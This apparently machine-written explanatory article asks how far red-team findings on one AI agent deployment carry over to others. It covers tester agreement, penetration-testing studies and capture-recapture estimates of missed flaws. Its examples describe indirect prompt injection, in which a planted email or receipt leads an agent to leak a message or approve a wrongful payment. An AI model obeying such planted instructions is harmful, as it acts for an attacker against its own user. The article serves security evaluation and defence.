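# How far red team findings on one AI deployment generalize to others

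## What counts as a finding, a deployment and generalization

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find ways of making it fail. The US government's official definition, in the glossary entry *red team* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a group that imitates the abilities of a likely adversary. The group aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. Penetration testing is a narrower activity, a time-limited and authorized attempt to break into a computer system and report the flaws found. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it to a doctor's check of blood pressure and cholesterol.

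Organizations now commission red team exercises for AI systems, and they usually want to apply the results beyond what was tested. For example, a team attacks one assistant for two weeks, and the owner wants to draw conclusions about next month's version or the organization's other assistants. How far such conclusions are justified depends first on exactly what the team attacked and what it showed.

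The systems being tested are increasingly AI agents. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. An agent adds software that lets the model act. The model's output selects a tool, such as a database query or an email function, the software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, concludes that the security boundary expands from the model to the workflow around it, because an agent can edit files, run code and send requests.

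Agents are exposed to prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, traces the problem to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker who can supply data can therefore try to pass it off as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and enters the text themselves. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and needs no direct access to the agent. The victim is then often the agent's own user. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a center within NIST, also calls this agent hijacking.

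### The parts of a deployment

A company might run two agents on the same model, one that helps employees with their email and one that approves or rejects expense claims. Each agent is a deployment, meaning one AI system in use, and has seven parts.

| Part | Email assistant | Expense-approval agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Shared | Shared |
| Instructions | Help the employee answer mail | Apply the company's expense policy |
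| Scaffold (the software that runs the steps) | Handles one request, then waits for the employee | Works through a queue of claims overnight |
| Tools | Search, draft, forward and send mail | Read receipts, look up policy, approve or reject |
| Permissions | One employee's mailbox | All employees' claims, payments up to $500 |
| Data sources | Mail from anyone in the world | Forms and receipts that employees upload |
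| Safeguards | A filter screens incoming mail | A manager reviews claims above $500 |

Other authors divide agents a little differently. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, treats memory as a separate component, while the table would count stored notes from earlier sessions as a data source. Recording every part of the deployment matters more than exactly how the parts are divided. Even deployments that use "the same model" can differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and these settings can change how often an attack succeeds.

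The data sources row probably shows the biggest difference between the two agents. Anyone with an internet connection can send text to the email assistant, but to reach the expense agent, an attacker has to be an employee or a supplier whose invoice an employee uploads. Each agent's tools determine what an attacker gains, which is a leaked message from the email assistant and a wrongful payment from the expense agent.

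NIST gives reasons to expect deployments to share some weaknesses and differ in others. Many applications use one of a small number of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers build on), so a weakness in one model can affect every application that uses it. Each application also adds its own attack routes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current testing concentrates on how models behave and neglects how they work inside applications.

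There is some direct evidence that a model's behavior depends on what surrounds it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a blinded test of three models under four scaffolds. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score to the top of the scale on one measure of how it interacts with users, but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. The sample was small (180 in all) and the test did not measure resistance to attack, so it is only weak evidence about security. It does suggest that a scaffold, or a safeguard inside one, may affect different models differently.

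### What a single result establishes

A finding is a flaw or successful attack that a tester has demonstrated and reported. For example, a tester might send an employee an email containing planted instructions that cause the email assistant to forward a confidential message to an outside address. For others to use the finding, the tester has to record the configuration (the state of all seven parts at the time), the attack, and the standard used to judge it a success.

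That last item is easy to skip. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests that other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly break the provider's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A tester who counts every compliant answer to those ten as a success will report successes that are not flaws. In the email case, teams might also disagree about whether to report a finding if the assistant had drafted the forward but not sent it.

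Once the standard is settled, a single successful attack proves that the tested configuration has a flaw, even if later attacks on the same configuration fail. A clean result, meaning a test that reports no successful attack of the kind sought, proves only that these testers did not succeed.

Security specialists understood this long before AI agents. Geer and Harthorne (2002), in *Penetration Testing: A Duet*, argued that penetration testing can at most be "the science of insecurity". To prove a system secure, a tester would have to rule out every way it could be insecure. Nobody has a complete list of those ways, and new technology keeps adding more. They too compared the tester to a doctor, who cannot prove that a patient has no hidden disease. This fits reasonably well with the NCSC's comparison, since a check-up is informative about blood pressure and cholesterol, which are on the doctor's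 list of things to check.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) adds that security is a claim about the future, so no period of trouble-free use rules out a break-in tomorrow. Herley mentions having used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not make the password secure. Claiming less is at best a partial remedy. No test can show that an assistant is secure, but records can confirm or refute the claim that, in a particular configuration, it resisted 200 specific attempts in March.

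Bishop (2007), in *About Penetration Testing*, allowed testers to claim slightly more than that, namely that the specific flaws they looked for and failed to find are absent. Even this seems too generous for AI agents, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. A planted email that failed once may work on the next attempt.

The asymmetry concerns proof, but an owner also wants to estimate the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly each kind of result should shift belief about that rate. If one system fails on 1 prompt in 100 and another on 1 in 200, the worse one should fail about five times in a test of 520 prompts, so a test with no failures is strong evidence that the tested system is the better one. A test with only one failure also favors the better one, although it proves that a flaw exists.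 If both failure rates were a thousand times lower, 520 prompts without a failure would be almost no evidence for either system.

How to read a result also depends on why someone ordered the test. Schneier (2007), in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, observed that "penetration testing" covers both breaking in to show that it is possible and documenting vulnerabilities. The US federal control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* also names two uses, validating vulnerabilities and determining how well a system resists adversaries within limits of time, resources and skills. A team that only has to show that a break-in is possible can stop at its first success, so a single finding in its report is not evidence that the system had only one flaw. A team measuring resistance has to continue after a success and count its failed attempts too.

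Some tests exist mainly to obtain a certificate. In *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, Michel (2017), a professional tester, describes an engagement in which the security of an entire cloud infrastructure was judged by two network addresses. Michel blames such narrow scopes partly on companies choosing and paying their own auditors, and partly on the markets that a certificate opens. This is one practitioner's experience, with no figures on how common the problem is, but it is a good reason to ask what a test left out before asking how far its result generalizes.

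### Five meanings of "does it generalize?"

In the earlier example, a planted email made the assistant leak a message. Someone who asks whether that finding generalizes could want to know any of five things.

Someone who asks whether a finding generalizes may want to know whether a different team, given the same assistant and brief, would have found the same flaw, a different one, or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a red team's composition and instructions among the factors that significantly influence results, and notes that researchers have questioned whether red teaming is reproducible.

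Or they may be asking about another run of the same test, in which the tester sends the same email to the same assistant again. The result may differ because the model's output varies by chance. A single success could come from an attack that works nine times in ten or from one that works once in a hundred.

The tester may have had two weeks and a few dozen attempts, while an adaptive attacker, who rewrites the email after each failure, may have months. NIST warns that evaluations can underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could do. This matters most for clean results, because more time or attempts can turn a clean result into a finding but cannot undo a finding.

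By generalization, most people probably mean generalization to another deployment, for example whether the finding on the email assistant is evidence about the expense agent. In that case, the tester, the number of attempts and the date can all stay fixed while the target changes.

A finding may also not generalize to a later date. NIST describes evaluations as measurements at a particular moment, which new attacks, further training or improved capabilities can make outdated. The company can also make its own result outdated by giving the assistant a new tool.

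The answers to these five questions are largely independent. The planted email might work on every run against the assistant but never against the expense agent, which cannot forward mail. A different attack might succeed on one attempt in fifty against both. If a report says only that "the result was reproducible", it probably means that the attack worked again on another run, which leaves the other four questions open.

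### The attack, the weakness and the rate

Even after narrowing the question to another deployment, three different claims remain, and people slide between them easily.

The claim "this attack works elsewhere" is the most literal. To test it, the tester puts the text that fooled the email assistant in a receipt and submits it to the expense agent. If the agent does what the attacker wanted, the claim holds for that agent. If it doesn't, the reason may be trivial, since the text asks the agent to forward a message and the agent can't forward anything.

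"This type of weakness exists elsewhere" is a claim about the underlying flaw, in this case that the agent obeys instructions in material it should treat only as data. A copied attack that fails is poor evidence against this claim. The proper test is to write a new attack for the expense agent's own tools and data, perhaps a receipt whose text leads the agent to approve an expense that breaks policy. One success shows that the weakness exists in that configuration. A string of failures is a clean result, which does not prove that the weakness is absent.

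The claim that the success rate is the same elsewhere is much stronger. An attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, for a stated set of attacks and scenarios. Kaur points out that the rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and with what means) and how attempts are sampled, as well as on the model. The rate can therefore change even when the model does not.

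The results of the competition that CAISI helped to analyze support some claims about generalization better than others. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, so all 13 had this type of weakness. Some families of attack carried over to other models and scenarios, which supports the literal claim only for those families. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so a rate measured on one would have been a bad guide to the rate on another. However, the contest tested models in scenarios built for it, and a company's own deployment has tools and safeguards that the contest did not include.

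Claims about rates also fail in ways that are hard to see from the published number. Chouldechova and colleagues say rates can be compared only if the quantities are comparable in principle and the measurements are valid. They found a study that broke the first condition by comparing a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method with 31% for another. The 89% figure counted a request as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% figure used a single response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

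Their example for validity involves two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. An automated judge scores both with 80% accuracy but makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The company's two agents could have the same problem. A wrongful approval shows up in the payment records, but someone has to read a forwarded message and decide whether it was confidential. Equal measured success rates would therefore not mean that the two agents are equally easy to attack.

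## How far independent testers agree on the same system

Suppose the company hires two red teams to test the same email assistant, gives them the same brief and two weeks, and keeps them from talking to each other. If both teams report the same flaws, the company can read either report as a description of the assistant, but if the lists barely match, each report depends heavily on who wrote it.

The best measurements of agreement between testers come from ordinary computer systems, where researchers have had several testers attack the same target and compared their reports. A simple measure is overlap, the number of flaws both testers reported divided by the number at least one reported. If two teams report ten flaws each and four are the same, they have reported 16 different flaws in total, so the overlap is 4 out of 16, or 25%.

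### Ten student teams and a fictional bank

*Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the competition's 2019 final, in which ten teams of university students attacked the 41-machine network of DinoBank, a fictional bank. Each team had its own copy of the network, so no team could see or disturb another's work. The teams had 13 hours over two days to find as many flaws as they could, and then reported them with suggested fixes.

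The ten teams made 98 reports covering 37 distinct flaws. Teams reported an average of 9.8 flaws each, and individual totals ran from 4 to 18. Even the best team missed just over half of the 37 flaws.

| Teams that reported the flaw | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |

Two average teams in Meyers and colleagues' data shared about 26% of the flaws they found between them. Meyers and colleagues did not calculate this overlap, but it follows from their table of which teams found which flaws. The ten teams form 45 pairs. A flaw found by one team is shared by no pairs, a flaw found by two teams is shared by one pair, a flaw found by three teams is shared by three pairs, and a flaw found by every team is shared by all 45. Adding these counts over the 37 flaws gives 183, so the average pair shared 183/45, or about 4.1 flaws.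 Two average teams report 19.6 flaws in total, or 15.5 when shared flaws are counted once, and 4.1 is about 26% of 15.5.

Two easy flaws raise this figure a lot. Every team found a database that still had its default password and a file server that let anyone log in. Without those two, the average pair shared 2.1 flaws out of 13.5, or 15%.

An owner who has only one report may care more about the chance that another randomly chosen team also reported a given flaw from it. That chance is 4.1 out of 9.8, or about 41%. Hiring that other team would have added, on average, 5.7 new flaws to the original 9.8.

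Two teams that each find only about a quarter of the flaws will often find different ones by chance, so low overlap doesn't require the teams to have different specialties. If every team had drawn its findings at random from the 37 flaws, the average pair would have shared 2.5 of them. The actual average was 4.1. Most of that difference comes from the two easy flaws, which every team found. Without them, the random figure is 1.7 and the actual figure is 2.1, so one team's report helped only a little in predicting the rest of another's.

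The study is an imperfect measure of agreement. The researchers did not know how many flaws the organizers had planted, so the 37 are only the ones that somebody reported. They also left out a few reported flaws in the cash machine and telephone systems because they had no logs from those systems. The counts come from the teams' reports, so a flaw that a team noticed but didn't write up counts as a miss.

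### Ten professionals and a real network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with professionals and a live target. The researchers paid ten testers $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Most held professional certifications, and several had found serious flaws in software with more than 500,000 users. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work during four days of access.

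The professionals found 49 distinct flaws in total, and each person found between 3 and 13. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

The study's appendix lists every finding, so the same calculation is possible as for the students. About 40 of the 49 flaws were found by only one professional. On average, two professionals shared roughly one flaw out of 13, an overlap of 8% to 10%. These figures are approximate because the list gives short titles, and it isn't always clear whether two titles describe the same flaw. Drawing flaws at random from the 49 would have produced almost the same result, about 0.9 shared flaws per pair.

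The two testers with the most findings, 13 each, had no flaw in common, judging by the titles of their findings. The closest match involved a type of device for managing servers remotely. One tester got into such a device with a default password, and the other reported that one was running outdated software. The tester who used the default password had the highest overall score in the study, but reported nothing about the remote-control device that gave most of the other testers full control of a Windows computer.

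All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. Any one of them could therefore have shown a university that a skilled outsider with a student account could take over important machines, but the list of flaws to fix would have varied greatly with the tester.

That kind of agreement probably depends on the target having many serious flaws. If a system has only one or two, finding a way in may depend on who tests it. The blog post *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes a small experiment in which seven cheap freelancers tested a login form with two planted flaws. One found the first flaw, another found the second, and five found neither.

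### People and AI agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues also let AI agents attack the university network. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran it in two configurations with different models and counted the first ten hours of each run. Each configuration submitted 11 findings. One had 9 valid findings and placed second overall on a score combining technical difficulty and severity, while the other had 6 valid findings. Both used models from 2025, so their ranking against people is probably out of date.

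The reasons ARTEMIS and the professionals found different flaws are more useful than the ranking. According to Lin and colleagues, 80% of the professionals found the flaw in the remote-control device. Exploiting it required a graphical interface in a web browser, which ARTEMIS could not use well. One ARTEMIS configuration reported some minor faults in the device and moved on.

The opposite happened with an old server-management device. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page, and the human testers gave up. ARTEMIS worked from the command line, where it could skip the check that had stopped the browsers, and it got in with a default password in both configurations. Six of the ten professionals had found the same flaw on a newer device whose page did load. They clearly knew about this type of flaw, but their tools kept them from finding it on the old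 device.

Several other ARTEMIS findings have no obvious counterpart in the human reports, including a public file server that was already hosting malware. An owner who can afford two tests may therefore learn more from one by a person and one by an agent than from two by people. But the study was too small to test that properly, and its authors say it was too small for statistical comparisons in general.

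The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With a two-hour limit for each attempt, it found all four at least once. It found one of them, which exposed users' login details through a database query, only with the most detailed hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly struggled to recognize where a flaw might be, and that it could usually carry out the attack once it knew. Chance variation between runs may also explain some of the misses, since the researchers tried each hint level only once per flaw.

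### Different methods on the same software

Testers disagree partly because they use different methods. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied four methods to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

| Method | What it involves | Flaws | Flaws that no other method found |
|---|---|---|---|
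| Systematic penetration testing | People write test cases from a security standard and carry them out | 37 | 11 |
| Exploratory penetration testing | People attack the running system as they think best | 185 | 157 |
| Dynamic scanning | Tools send test inputs to the running system | 23 | 13 |
| Static scanning | Tools search the source code for risky patterns | 823 | 822 |

Of the 1,033 distinct flaws, 1,003 were found with only one method. Only one flaw, an error page that revealed information about the system, was found with all four.

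The 97% figure exaggerates the disagreement because static scanning reads code, while the other three methods attack a running system. The researchers also classed 681 of the 823 flaws that scanning found as less severe. The other three methods together found 211 flaws, and at least two of them found 30 of these, or 14%, which is still a low share. The planned test cases overlapped most with the rest, since another method also found 26 of the 37 flaws they found.

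Even two tools of the same kind hardly agreed. In the same code, one static scanner found 598 flaws and the other found 235, with only ten in common. Elder and colleagues note that one scanner found 58 injection flaws, in which the system treats an attacker's input as commands, while the other found none. A tool's results depend on which patterns its makers programmed it to look for. Two automated attack tools used on the same AI agents might disagree in a similar way, although this study didn't test that.

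The flaws from exploratory testing came from a class exercise described in *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard* (Elder, Shu and colleagues, 2021). In it, 63 students, most with little or no security experience before the course, each spent three hours attacking OpenMRS. They wrote more than 450 reports, which the researchers reduced to 191 distinct flaws, or about 2.4 reports per flaw from 63 people, even before removing false reports. Some of the students worked in teams that seem to have divided the system among their members, which would have made them agree less than independent testers.

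### Why testers disagree

Differences in skill affect how many flaws testers find, but they don't fully explain why testers find different ones. The student teams found 4 to 18 flaws and the professionals 3 to 13. Lin and colleagues observed that the weaker professionals relied too much on automated tools without checking the output, while the strongest combined scanning with careful manual work. But the two professionals who each found 13 flaws had none in common. If skill alone explained the differences, a weaker tester's findings would mostly be a subset of a stronger tester's, and in these data they are not.

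Thirty hired developers reviewed the code of a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

It is unclear whether testers would agree more if they had more time. The professionals kept submitting new findings throughout their ten hours, and Lin and colleagues say most penetration tests last one to two weeks. With more time, the professionals would probably have found more of the same flaws as each other. The students made most of their discoveries early. Meyers and colleagues could date 45 of the 98 discoveries, of which 43 came in the first six hours of the competition and two in the last seven. Perhaps the teams had turned to exploiting what they had found or writing their reports, but it seems that more time alone would not have made their lists more alike.

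Testers who follow the same method can also report different flaws, because small early decisions affect where they look. The students and the professionals started with similar scans of the network, but the professionals then had thousands of machines to choose from. One professional noticed a directory server in the scan results, noted that it was worth investigating later, and never went back to it. Other testers reported that a server of this kind let anyone read its records, which the researchers rated as a critical flaw.

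Finally, testers differ in what they think is worth reporting. Three of the professionals reported that a group of remote-control devices still had default passwords. One rated this critical, another high and the third informational. The researchers rated it critical. Another tester found a directory server that exposed data on 27,000 users and rated the flaw informational. The two testers who gave informational ratings reported the flaws anyway because the instructions asked them to document minor findings too. In an ordinary commercial test, a tester might leave findings they consider informational out of the report.

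Two reports on the same system may also legitimately differ because the client asked for different things. The testing firm TrustedSec, in *Why is this finding on my pentest report?*, tells customers that it routinely adjusts reports to their feedback. It can leave out issues they already know about or move them to an appendix, and it spends more time on areas they care about.

### Do students and large networks exaggerate the problem?

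A company that hires an established firm to test one AI assistant might doubt that these results apply to it, because the ten teams were students and the professionals had far too many machines to examine in ten hours.

Meyers and colleagues defend the use of students by pointing out that the teams had to win a regional contest to reach the final, that they had the same tools as professionals, and that other research has found that students and professional developers behave similarly on some security tasks. That research is about people who write software, so it is only indirect evidence about people who attack it.

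The professionals' findings in the other study overlapped by 8% to 10%, compared with 26% for the students. This counts against inexperience as the main cause of disagreement, but not conclusively, because the professionals' network had about 200 times as many machines. A larger network would probably reduce overlap even among equally skilled testers, and Lin and colleagues attribute the scattered findings partly to the size of the target. None of these studies put students and professionals on the same network, so they can't separate the effect of experience from that of network size.

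The system's size probably exaggerates the disagreement, but the number of flaws may matter more than the number of machines. OpenMRS is a single application, yet 80 of the 191 flaws the students found were of one type, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. An application with hundreds of input fields can have that flaw in many places, so two students who are both good at finding it could still report different fields.

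Testers have less room to differ on very small targets, but they don't necessarily agree. The 30 developers had only seven known flaws to find, and the freelancers had only one login form to test. The freelancers' prices started at $20, however, so their results are weak evidence about competent professionals.

The most useful study for a buyer would have several established firms test one system under normal commercial conditions, but no such study appears to have been published. Meyers and colleagues used competition data partly because real organizations don't release the detailed results of their penetration tests. Firms have little reason to volunteer for such a comparison, and a client would have to pay for the same test several times.

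Knowles, Baron and McGarr found in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* that clients receive "ambiguous and inconsistent services". They place the problem mainly at the beginning and end of an engagement, and doubt that standardizing the testing methods would solve it. Lancaster University's announcement of the research, *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards*, adds that some providers see competitors selling vulnerability assessments as penetration tests. A vulnerability assessment usually lists known weaknesses without trying to exploit them. Two firms could therefore disagree because they sold different services under the same name. Neither source gives an overlap figure for professional firms, which could be higher or lower than the 8% to 10% among the ten individuals.

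### Do testers agree more about severe flaws?

Low overlap would matter less if testers mostly missed each other's minor findings and agreed on the dangerous ones. There is some support for this in the professionals' results. Of the 11 or 12 flaws that the researchers rated critical, two or more people found 5. Of the other 37 or 38, two or more people found only 4. (The uncertainty again comes from matching the titles.)

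The testers were told to prioritize high-severity flaws, which may explain part of this difference. Some of the critical flaws were also very easy to find. The device that gave control of a Windows computer required no password, and the server-management devices had a well-known default password. Finding a critical flaw that takes more work can still depend on one person. Only one of the ten professionals found the database flaw that exposed users' login details, and only one found a mail server that allowed people to send email in the university's name.

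The other studies give no clear support. Meyers and colleagues did not rate severity. Eight of the ten student teams found a way to run their own code through the database, which is a serious flaw, but only three found a way to run it by uploading an image. The two flaws that every team found stand out more for being easy to find than for being severe, since checking for a default password is among the first things a tester does.

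For OpenMRS, the published counts allow a rough check of whether more methods find the severe flaws. Across all four methods, an average of 1.08 methods found each more severe flaw and 1.01 found each less severe one. Without static scanning, which produced hundreds of minor findings, this tiny advantage reverses, with averages of about 1.14 for more severe flaws and 1.3 for less severe ones. That comparison includes only about two dozen less severe flaws, so the reversal could easily be chance. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a second tester would have found the same severe flaws as the first.

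### What counts as the same flaw in an AI agent

These overlap figures all depend on how the researchers decided whether two findings were the same. Elder and colleagues merged three OpenMRS flaws into one after learning that the faulty pages used a shared search function. In the university study, one professional reported three generations of the same outdated management device as three separate flaws. Another tester might have reported them as one, which would have changed the overlap even though the same devices had been found.

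This problem is much worse for an AI agent. Suppose one red team gets the email assistant to leak a confidential message with a fake request from the legal department, and another does it with a fake calendar invitation. The two teams' findings don't overlap at all if we count attack texts, but they overlap completely if we count underlying weaknesses. Both counts are reasonable. The company can use the count of weaknesses to see what it has to fix, and the count of attacks to see how many different ways in the testers found.

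A company that wants to compare two red teams should choose the counting rule before seeing their reports. It should also ask both teams to report findings they consider minor and anything they noticed but did not pursue. Otherwise it can't tell whether a team missed a weakness or decided not to mention it.

The percentages from the bank and the university network shouldn't be applied directly to AI agents, because an assistant has far fewer parts than a network with 8,000 machines, but attackers can phrase an email in countless ways. The causes of disagreement probably do apply to agents too. One team may spend its two weeks on planted emails and never examine the assistant's search tool, and another may use an automated attack program that only tries certain kinds of prompt injection. If the company can pay for two teams, it will probably learn more from teams that work differently than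 from two that use the same tools.

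## Estimating the flaws a test missed

When two red teams test the same assistant separately, the overlap between their reports helps estimate how many flaws both teams missed. There are probably few if the teams mostly found the same flaws, and many if they rarely did.

Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. They call this method capture-recapture. In security testing, the first team's report does the marking:

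N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of flaws the first team found, n2 is the number the second team found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose two teams each report ten flaws in the email assistant, and four of the flaws are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the assistant, there are 25 in total (10 × 10 / 4). The teams have reported 16 different flaws, so about nine are still unknown. This estimate is very sensitive to the number of shared flaws. If the teams shared two instead of four, the estimated total would be 50, and 32 would still be unknown.

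### Ten teams at the fictional bank

An estimate based on only two reports can be far too low. When ten student teams attacked the DinoBank network, each team found 9.8 flaws on average, and two teams had an average of 4.07 in common. Those averages give an estimate of about 24 flaws in total, but the ten teams together reported 37.

An estimator called Chao2 uses all ten reports at once. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, explain how ecologists use it to estimate the number of species in an area from several separate surveys. With teams as surveys and flaws as species, the formula is:

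N = S + ((T − 1) / T) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| S | Different flaws reported by at least one team | 37 |
| T | Number of teams | 10 |
| Q1 | Flaws reported by exactly one team | 16 |
| Q2 | Flaws reported by exactly two teams | 7 |
| N | Estimated total number of flaws | About 53 |

The second part of the formula estimates the number of missed flaws, here 0.9 × 256 / 14, or about 16.5. A bias-corrected form replaces Q1² with Q1 × (Q1 − 1) and Q2 with Q2 + 1. It gives 13.5 missed flaws and a total of about 50. Ten teams with 13 hours each therefore probably left at least a quarter of the flaws unreported.

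The formula relies on the rarely found flaws because the common ones give almost no information about how many were missed. Each team reported an average of 1.6 flaws that no other team did (16 / 10), so an eleventh team should add about 1.6 more. Chao and Colwell also show how to estimate the chance that a new team would find a flaw that exactly one team has reported. For the bank, this chance is 2 × 7 / (9 × 16), or about 9.7%. If the missed flaws are as hard to find as those, there must be about 16.5 of them for a new team to find 1.6.

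But flaws that ten teams missed are probably harder to find than flaws that only one team found. If a new team had only half that chance of finding each missed flaw, there would be about 33 missed flaws and 70 in total. Chao and Colwell therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound. Their method gives a 95% interval of 42 to 92 flaws for the bank, but this covers only random variation in the lower bound, so the true number could be above 92.

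The professionals who attacked the university network missed far more flaws. About 40 of the 49 flaws they found had only one finder each, and at most about seven had exactly two. The bias-corrected estimate is therefore a total of at least about 137. That is plausible for ten people who each spent about ten hours on a network of 8,000 machines, although the figure depends on matching flaws by their short titles.

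### What makes the estimate too high or too low

These estimates assume that all flaws are about equally easy to find, the testers work independently, the target stays the same, and someone has matched duplicate findings correctly. The two-team formula doesn't require the teams to be equally skilled.

| Problem | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Some flaws are much easier to find than others | Too low |
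| Testers share tools, checklists or tips | Too low |
| Testers divide the system between them | Too high |
| The owner fixes the first team's findings before the second team starts | Too high |
| Two reports of the same flaw count as two flaws | Too high |
| Two different flaws count as one | Too low |

Unequal difficulty can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the email assistant has 50 flaws. Five are so obvious that every team finds them, and each team has a one-in-nine chance of finding each of the other 45. Two teams will then find about ten flaws each, with about 5.6 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of 18 instead of 50.

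The two-tester formula can also overestimate the number of flaws. Scanning the source code of OpenMRS, a medical records system, revealed 823 flaws, and three other methods revealed 211. Only one flaw was on both lists, so the formula gives 823 × 211 / 1, or more than 170,000 flaws. There is no reason to believe this number, because code scanners and people attacking a running system look for different things.

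Fixing flaws between tests causes a similar error. If the company repairs six of the first team's ten findings before the second team arrives, the second team can find at most four of them. The low overlap then looks like evidence of many undiscovered flaws. Adding a tool between the tests distorts the estimate less. If the old flaws remain, the formula estimates the number present during the second test.

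A single decision about whether two findings are the same flaw can also change the estimate. The bank's list includes two ways for an attacker to discover valid usernames, one through a registration page and one through the login system. Only one team reported each. If these were different teams, counting the two findings as one flaw would change Q1 from 16 to 14 and Q2 from 7 to 8, lowering the Chao2 estimate from 53 to 47.

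Some flaws are easier to find than others, and testers often use similar tools, so the estimate is usually too low. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable if both teams tested the whole system, nobody fixed anything in between, and someone removed duplicates and false reports. Otherwise, it could be too high or too low.

### Testers who agree and miss the same flaws

Suppose two firms run the same automated attack program on the email assistant, and the program never tries planted calendar invitations. Both firms miss every flaw of that kind. If each reports the same 20 flaws, the formula gives a total of 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, which implies that no flaws were missed. More firms using the same program would only make the estimate look more certain.

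Something like this happened on the university network, where the AI agent got into an old server-management device that the professionals' browsers could not open. Because all the professionals had the same obstacle, comparing their reports could not have revealed the device's flaw.

AI tools may make such agreement among testers more common. The Serbian news item *AI lovci na bagove zatrpali Linux bezbednosnu listu* (2026) describes several researchers who used the same AI systems on Linux, got the same or very similar results, and submitted them as separate reports. Because the researchers used the same systems, their reports are closer to a single test than to several independent ones.

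If two red teams work differently, the low overlap in their findings may make the estimate of missed flaws too high, and if they work alike, the estimate will probably be too low. Hiring similar teams is still a poor solution, since finding flaws usually matters more than estimating how many were missed.

### Discovery curves and when to stop

A discovery curve shows how the number of different flaws grows with testing effort. For the bank, Chao and Colwell's formulas give the average number that a random group of teams would have found:

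| Number of teams | Average number of different flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 37.0 |

The second team adds 5.7 flaws on average, and the tenth adds 1.6. Finding 90% of the estimated 53 flaws would take about 12 more teams, for a total of 22. Since 53 is a lower bound, 22 teams might find less than 90% of the actual flaws.

Software testers can draw much longer curves with a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist and each distinct behavior of the software as a species. The chance that the next input reveals a new behavior is then roughly the number of behaviors seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far (the Good-Turing estimator).

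Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted the different paths that inputs took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of which had been taken only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the number of paths taken only once had fallen to 95, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes.

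The time since the last discovery would have suggested the opposite. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found no new path for 18 minutes, while at 24 hours it had found one 31 seconds earlier. A red team may be making the same mistake if it stops after two days without a finding, or continues because it found something this morning.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. Böhme suggests that the tester should probably stop at 24 hours, with an estimated 98% of the paths covered. But the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low, even with tens of millions of inputs. Estimates from a red team's few dozen attempts are likely to have much larger errors.

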